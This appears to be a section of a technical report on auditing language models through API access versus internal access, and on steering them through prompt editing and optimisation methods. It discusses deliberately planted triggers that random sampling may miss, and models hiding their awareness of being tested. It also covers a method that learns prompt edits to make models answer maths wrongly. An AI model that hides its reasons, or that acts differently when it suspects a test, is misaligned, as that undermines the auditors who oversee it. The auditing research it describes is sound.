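The strongest argument for inference-only testing is that it can run the model on an edited prompt. For behaviours with a cause in the prompt, no tool in the comparison was a close substitute for doing this.

Supporters of internal tools often argue that the tools are most useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. But there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.

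However, a correct guess can't always be tested through an API alone. In one of the four cases, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. A user might guess this cause, but would need to see the training data to confirm it.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries. Access to weights, activations and gradients allows stronger attacks and further training that can expose hidden abilities, while documents and training data help auditors decide where to look. An auditor with full access can also run every test available through an API, so the extra access can only add to the evidence.

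Their argument is strongest for behaviours that no tested prompt triggers. Suppose an analyst samples 4,714 prompts at random from a service's traffic, as many as in a CHIVE evaluation run, and none triggers the behaviour. The analyst can then be 95% confident that triggers make up less than about 0.06% of prompts. On a service that handles a million prompts a day, there could still be about 600 triggers. If someone has deliberately tied the behaviour to an unusual phrase, sampling ordinary traffic may never reveal it. CHIVE would also ignore a behaviour that appears in fewer than 30% of the replies to a prompt.

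Internal access may also help with causes that no prompt edit can isolate, such as a model's unstated awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic has used internal tools to look for this awareness in its own models, but no one can independently check the results. Self-explanations are even less reliable in such cases, because a model that hides its reasons could also hide them in its explanation.

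Auditors with access to a model's internals may still need to know what triggers a dormant behaviour. Activations exist only while a model processes a prompt, so a tool that reads activations from ordinary prompts can reveal the behaviour only if it leaves a trace in them. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves such traces, which is why auditors can find implanted secrets without knowing the trigger. It is unclear whether behaviours that arise during ordinary training also leave traces.

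## Using what was learned to steer the model

Steering means deliberately changing a model's behaviour. An analyst with inference-only access can do this only through the model's inputs and settings, so an edit that had a strong effect in a what-if test is a natural place to start.

### From an effect to a rule

In the randomNum test, Gemma misstated a function's range when the parameters were called max and min. A developer who wants correct explanations could use this finding in three ways:

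- As an input rule, a program renames such parameters before it sends the code, then restores the names in the reply.
- As an instruction, the system prompt tells the model to work out ranges from the arithmetic and ignore the names.
- As an example, the prompt includes another function with misleading names and a correct explanation of it.

The input rule has the best support because it applies the edit that was tested, but it works only where the program detects the cause. An instruction also covers misleading names nobody thought of, but it is a new edit and its effect may be weaker. For example, asking Gemma to look for bugs reduced the error much less than renaming the parameters did.

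Whichever form the developer chooses, they have to test it on prompts that weren't used to find the effect. Here, those are other scripts, some with misleading names and some with ordinary ones. The scripts with ordinary names show whether the change spoils explanations that were already correct.

### Learning which edits work

*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such rules. An atomic concept edit adds, removes or replaces one concept in a prompt. Replacing the man in "a man and his son playing frisbee in a park" with a woman also changes "his" to "her", because the edit applies to the concept and not just the word.

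The researchers, at Google DeepMind, start with a goal, a set of prompts and an evaluator that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method then has five steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model lists the concepts in each prompt, such as the frisbee, and others that the prompt could contain, such as the time of day or the son's age.
2. **Edit.** It proposes edits that might achieve the goal and rewrites the prompt for each one.
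3. **Score.** The target model answers each edited prompt, and the evaluator scores the reply.
4. **Learn.** A language model turns the results into a written list of good strategies, which tend to achieve the goal, and bad ones, which don't. Kalibhat and colleagues call this list a constitution.
5. **Apply.** The editing model follows the list on new prompts, making up to four edits in a row.

The aim is to find the list $\pi$ that maximises

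$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(a\mid x,t,\pi)}\bigl[f(M(\phi(x,a)))\bigr],$$

where $\phi(x,a)$ is prompt $x$ after edit $a$, $M$ gives the target model's reply, $f$ is the evaluator and $t$ is the goal.

Maximising this directly would require new edits and new replies for each draft of the list. The researchers instead query the target model at the start and reuse the results. They collected about 2,500 scored edits for one task, 1,200 for another and 400 for a third. A language model acts as a surrogate classifier, using a draft list to predict whether a given edit to a prompt succeeded. Another language model revises the list based on the wrong predictions, and the draft that yields the most accurate predictions goes into the next round.

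None of this learning requires the target model. Running 20 rounds on 1,200 edits in batches of 50 could produce up to 480 drafts. Trying each draft on 100 new edits would take up to 48,000 queries.

The three tasks were to get replies of fewer than 50 words (without telling the editing model the limit), to make a model answer solvable equations wrongly, and to make an image generator's pictures match their prompts less closely. The table compares the editing model's success with and without the list. The editing model had the same goal in both cases.

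| Task | Target models | Success without list | Success with list | Average relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 7 | 31% | 74% | 143% |
| Wrong answers in maths | 4 | 16% | 70% | 390% |
| Mismatched images | 3 | 82% | 94% | 16% |

Across the 14 combinations of task and model, the average relative increase was 186%. The paper describes this as a 1.86-fold boost, but a 186% increase means the success rate was about 2.9 times the baseline. The average falls to 142% without the maths result against OpenAI's o4-mini, where success rose from 10% to 87%, an increase of 768%.

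The comparison also doesn't show how much the learning contributed. For three of the seven models in the short-reply task, the final list predicted outcomes no better than the first draft, so most of the benefit may have come from the draft. The edited prompts also became more alike with the list. For GPT-5 nano on that task, a repetition score rose from 0.03 to 0.35.

The lists also suggest differences between models. GPT-5's list includes adding a distractor, a variable that the solution doesn't need, as a way to cause wrong answers. Adding unused variables appears as a bad strategy in the lists for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as does adding new variables in general in Gemini 2.5 Pro's list. Kalibhat and colleagues conclude that distractors confuse GPT-5 but have little effect on the other three models.

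They inferred this from the lists and did not report error rates with and without a distractor. In maths, the surrogate using these lists was right about only 67% to 78% of new edits, compared with 50% for guessing. A what-if test could check the finding by adding an unused variable to a new set of problems and comparing the error rates. Newer versions have replaced all four models, so the finding is more useful as an example of the method than as advice about current models.

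### Improving a prompt with 250 queries

In prompt optimisation, one language model repeatedly rewrites an instruction for another and keeps the versions that score best. Researchers have usually allowed hundreds or thousands of queries for this. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents BudgetAPO, a method designed for a cap of about 250 queries.

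BudgetAPO first tries the starting prompt on 16 questions and calculates $\hat\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores. It then sets the number of questions for comparing prompts to

$$s = \left(\frac{\hat\sigma}{0.10}\right)^2,$$

rounded, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. The aim is a standard error of 10 percentage points for each prompt's score. If the model gets half the questions right, $\hat\sigma$ is 0.5 and BudgetAPO uses 25 questions. If it gets 95% right, the formula gives 5, so BudgetAPO uses the minimum of 10.

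In each round, the optimising model receives the current prompt, its score and up to three failed answers, and writes two new prompts. BudgetAPO tests both on the same $s$ questions and accepts a new prompt only if it beats the current one. A budget of 250 queries allows 11 rounds when $s = 10$ but only 4 when $s = 25$, so scoring prompts more precisely leaves fewer rounds to search for better ones.

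Liu and colleagues compared BudgetAPO with five earlier methods on seven benchmarks and five models, with three runs of each combination. The table gives the average score on separate test questions, and how often each method used up its budget and returned the starting prompt unchanged.

| Method | Average score | Starting prompt returned |
|---|---|---|
| BudgetAPO | 63.5% | 13% |
| OPRO | 61.5% | 24% |
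| aPSF | 61.2% | 0% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.0% | 0% |
| GEPA | 59.9% | 86% |
| GrIPS | 59.8% | 16% |
| No optimisation | 59.0% | – |

GEPA did badly largely because its first validation pass can take 300 queries, more than the whole budget. With 1,000 queries on Gemma 4 31B, GEPA scored 71.9% and BudgetAPO scored 71.6%. BudgetAPO gains little from a larger budget. On GPT-OSS-20B, BudgetAPO scored 64.9% with 100 queries and 65.2% with 500.

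Many developers would probably see less than the 4.5-point improvement over no optimisation, because the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", contained nothing about the task. A carefully written prompt would leave less room for improvement. The budget excludes queries to the optimising model, and none of the five target models was a closed flagship.

A standard error of 10 points is large compared with these gains, even though comparing prompts on the same questions usually reduces the noise. Some of the accepted prompts will have scored higher by luck, so Liu and colleagues tested the final ones on new questions.

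### Choosing a prompt for two goals

A developer often wants to change one behaviour without making another worse. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) study how to choose from a fixed set of prompts when there are two goals. A bandit algorithm treats the prompts like slot machines with unknown payouts and decides which to try next. Like adaptive allocation in evaluation, this approach aims to use fewer queries where the answer is already clear.

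One version of the algorithm looks for the prompt that produces the best summaries while keeping them within a length limit. It tries each prompt a few times and ranks those that seem to meet the limit by summary quality. It places prompts that seem to break the limit below these, with the closest to meeting it first. It then drops the lowest-ranked prompts and runs more queries on the rest, until one is left.

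Li and colleagues tested this with up to 100 prompts and an average of 3 to 10 queries per prompt, against a baseline that divided the queries evenly. They measured quality by word overlap with a reference summary and counted it as zero if the chosen prompt clearly missed the length target. When choosing among 100 prompts for summarising news articles with Gemma 7B, the bandit algorithm scored 0.134 after 300 queries, while even allocation scored 0.044 after 1,000.

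In two of the four combinations of dataset and model, bandit methods achieved more than 80% and more than 90% of the best eligible prompt's quality, while even allocation achieved 20% to 50%. The advantage was smaller in the other two combinations. Both target models were small and old by current standards.

A second version looks for the Pareto set, the prompts that no other prompt beats on one goal without doing worse on the other, so it doesn't need a limit. With 8 to 10 queries per prompt, the bandit methods recovered about 90% of the true set's value, measured by the range of trade-offs it covers. Splitting the queries evenly among prompts recovered a little over 80%. This version is useful when the developer hasn't decided how much quality to give up for brevity, but someone still has to choose a prompt from the set.

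For a what-if test, the two goals could be to lower the rate of false refund promises and keep the rate of correct answers high. For example, the developer could consider only prompts that produce at least 95% correct answers, then choose the one with the fewest false promises.

### Steering through a small model

Some developers can train an open-weight model but not the closed one they want to steer. Proxy tuning combines the two. It trains a small model for the task and uses the change in that model's scores to adjust the large model's scores for each possible next token. In the version by Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, the combined score is

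$$s_{\text{final}} = s_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{untuned}}),$$

where $s_{\text{tuned}}$ and $s_{\text{untuned}}$ come from the small model after and before training, and $\alpha$ sets how much the difference between the target and the untrained small model counts. They mostly used 0.8.

An earlier method queries the target model on every training example, so that the small model learns to correct the target's particular mistakes. Xie and colleagues query it on about 1% of the examples, chosen to differ from one another, and fit a Gaussian process that predicts the target's scores on the rest. When a prediction is too uncertain, they query the target again.

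The main experiments used open models treated as closed. With Llama 2 7B as the small model and Llama 2 13B as the target, average accuracy across 11 datasets rose from 55.9% to 86.9%. During training, the method queried the target 1.4% as often as the earlier method, which reached 86.4%.

Most of that improvement came from the small model. Llama 2 7B scored 85.3% by itself after full training, so the larger model added less than 2 points. With two Mistral models, the trained small model scored slightly higher alone (87.5%) than in combination with the large one (87.2%). A developer should therefore test the small model by itself before paying for the large one.

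Xie and colleagues also ran one test on a commercial API. On 275 examples, Qwen-Plus was right 90.9% of the time by itself and 93.5% when they combined it with a trained 14-billion-parameter model, a difference of 7 examples. The trained model alone got 3 fewer examples right than the combination. Training it took 31 queries to Qwen-Plus.

The larger obstacle is that the method needs the target's token probabilities for every answer, not just during training, and many closed APIs don't return them. Qwen-Plus returned them for the five most likely tokens, which was enough for a yes/no task. For a long reply, the program would have to combine the scores before choosing each token, so it would need a new request for each token and a way to make the target continue a partly written reply. This isn't possible with Anthropic's newer models, which reject prefilled replies.

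### Side effects that nobody measured

An optimiser improves whatever the evaluator scores. In Kalibhat and colleagues' short-reply task, the evaluator only counted words, so a useless ten-word reply was a success. The score would not show whether an edit had shortened replies by removing a safety warning.

Liu and colleagues checked for one kind of side effect by testing BudgetAPO's prompts on tasks other than the ones they were optimised for. Across five tasks, a prompt raised the score on its own task by 7.1 points on average and lowered scores on the others by 0.3. The effect on other tasks varied widely, and prompts for two instruction-following tasks raised each other's scores by 12 and 19 points. Even on the intended task, 13% of BudgetAPO's rewritten prompts scored more than a point below the starting prompt. Its prompts also produced shorter replies, averaging 146 words compared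 with 156 to 190 for the other methods, although brevity is not an explicit goal of BudgetAPO.

If the developer can name a possible side effect, they can write an evaluator for it and set a limit, as in the bandit method. To look for others, they can sample ordinary prompts unrelated to the target behaviour and collect replies with and without the new instruction. They can then use the permutation test described earlier to check whether the replies differ in meaning, and read the most different pairs to see how.

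As with rare triggers, a clean result doesn't rule out a side effect that appears in only a small share of replies.

### Long conversations

An instruction that works on a single prompt may become less effective after many turns, as the conversation fills with other text. The experiments in this section don't test this, because they score replies to single prompts.

A developer can test whether an instruction loses its effect over a long conversation by asking the same question at the end of conversations of 1, 10 and 30 turns, with and without the instruction at the start. Suppose the behaviour occurs 60% of the time without the instruction at every length, but rises from 5% to 20% to 45% with it. The instruction's effect has shrunk from 55 percentage points to 15. The earlier turns should cover ordinary topics in some conversations and include examples that contradict the instruction in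 others, because length and contrary examples could each weaken it.

If the effect fades, the developer can repeat the instruction later in the conversation, which many APIs allow without changing the earlier turns. Repetition needs its own test for side effects, because a model that receives the same reminder every few turns may start to mention it or apply it where it doesn't belong.

### When the model changes

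A prompt tuned for one model may not suit the next. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, moved prompts optimised for GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows how updating a prompt can go wrong.

They compared two ways of optimising the old prompts for the new model. The standard method revises a prompt using only the model's wrong answers. Their own method, TRAS, also uses right answers to identify which parts of the prompt to keep. It collects two suggestions based on wrong answers and two based on right answers, then merges them so that one odd suggestion has less influence. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

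| Task | Default prompt | Old prompt, unchanged | Revised from errors only | Revised with TRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging causes | 71.8% | 74.2% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| Recognising shapes | 54.8% | 58.2% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Questions about a table | 92.9% | 95.8% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| Comparing sentences | 69.9% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 88.3% |
| Judging what follows from a text | 79.3% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 87.5% |

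The old prompts still helped a little on the new model. But on three of the five tasks, revising them based only on errors worked worse than leaving them unchanged. Davari and colleagues attribute this to revisions that fix a few failures by deleting instructions that other answers depended on. TRAS avoided the loss, but it took about 2,800 to 9,000 API calls per task, far more than BudgetAPO's cap.

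Changing the model can also raise scores more than improving the prompt. On the questions about a table, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60.5% with the default prompt and 68.6% after optimisation with TRAS, while GPT-4o scored 92.9% with the default. After an upgrade, the developer should therefore test the new model both with and without the old instruction. If the original problem has gone, the developer can remove the instruction and avoid its side effects.

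### Prompting compared with changing activations

With an open-weight model, an analyst can steer by changing activations instead of text. A common method averages the model's activations on texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the difference to its activations while the model writes.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of steering with prompting in *AxBench*, using two Gemma 2 models. A judge model rated how well each reply expressed a chosen concept, followed the user's request and read as fluent text. A reply that failed on any of the three scored zero overall. Prompting did better than every activation method they tested, and features from sparse autoencoders did much worse. Someone with only API access may therefore lose little when adding a concept that words can describe.

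*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained its changes to activations on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and came closer than earlier methods to matching prompting on Gemma models. When used to suppress a concept, the trained changes also withstood user messages that overcame a written instruction. A user's message can counter an instruction because both are text the model reads, but it can't remove a change that the software applies to the activations.

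The analyst of a closed model also can't precisely control how strong a change is. Someone who adds a vector to the activations can double or halve it, but there is no fixed ratio between "be slightly more cautious" and "be much more cautious". Some changes are hard to make with words at all. Anthropic could make Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less by altering its activations, while an outside analyst could only write "this is not a test", which might make the model suspect one.
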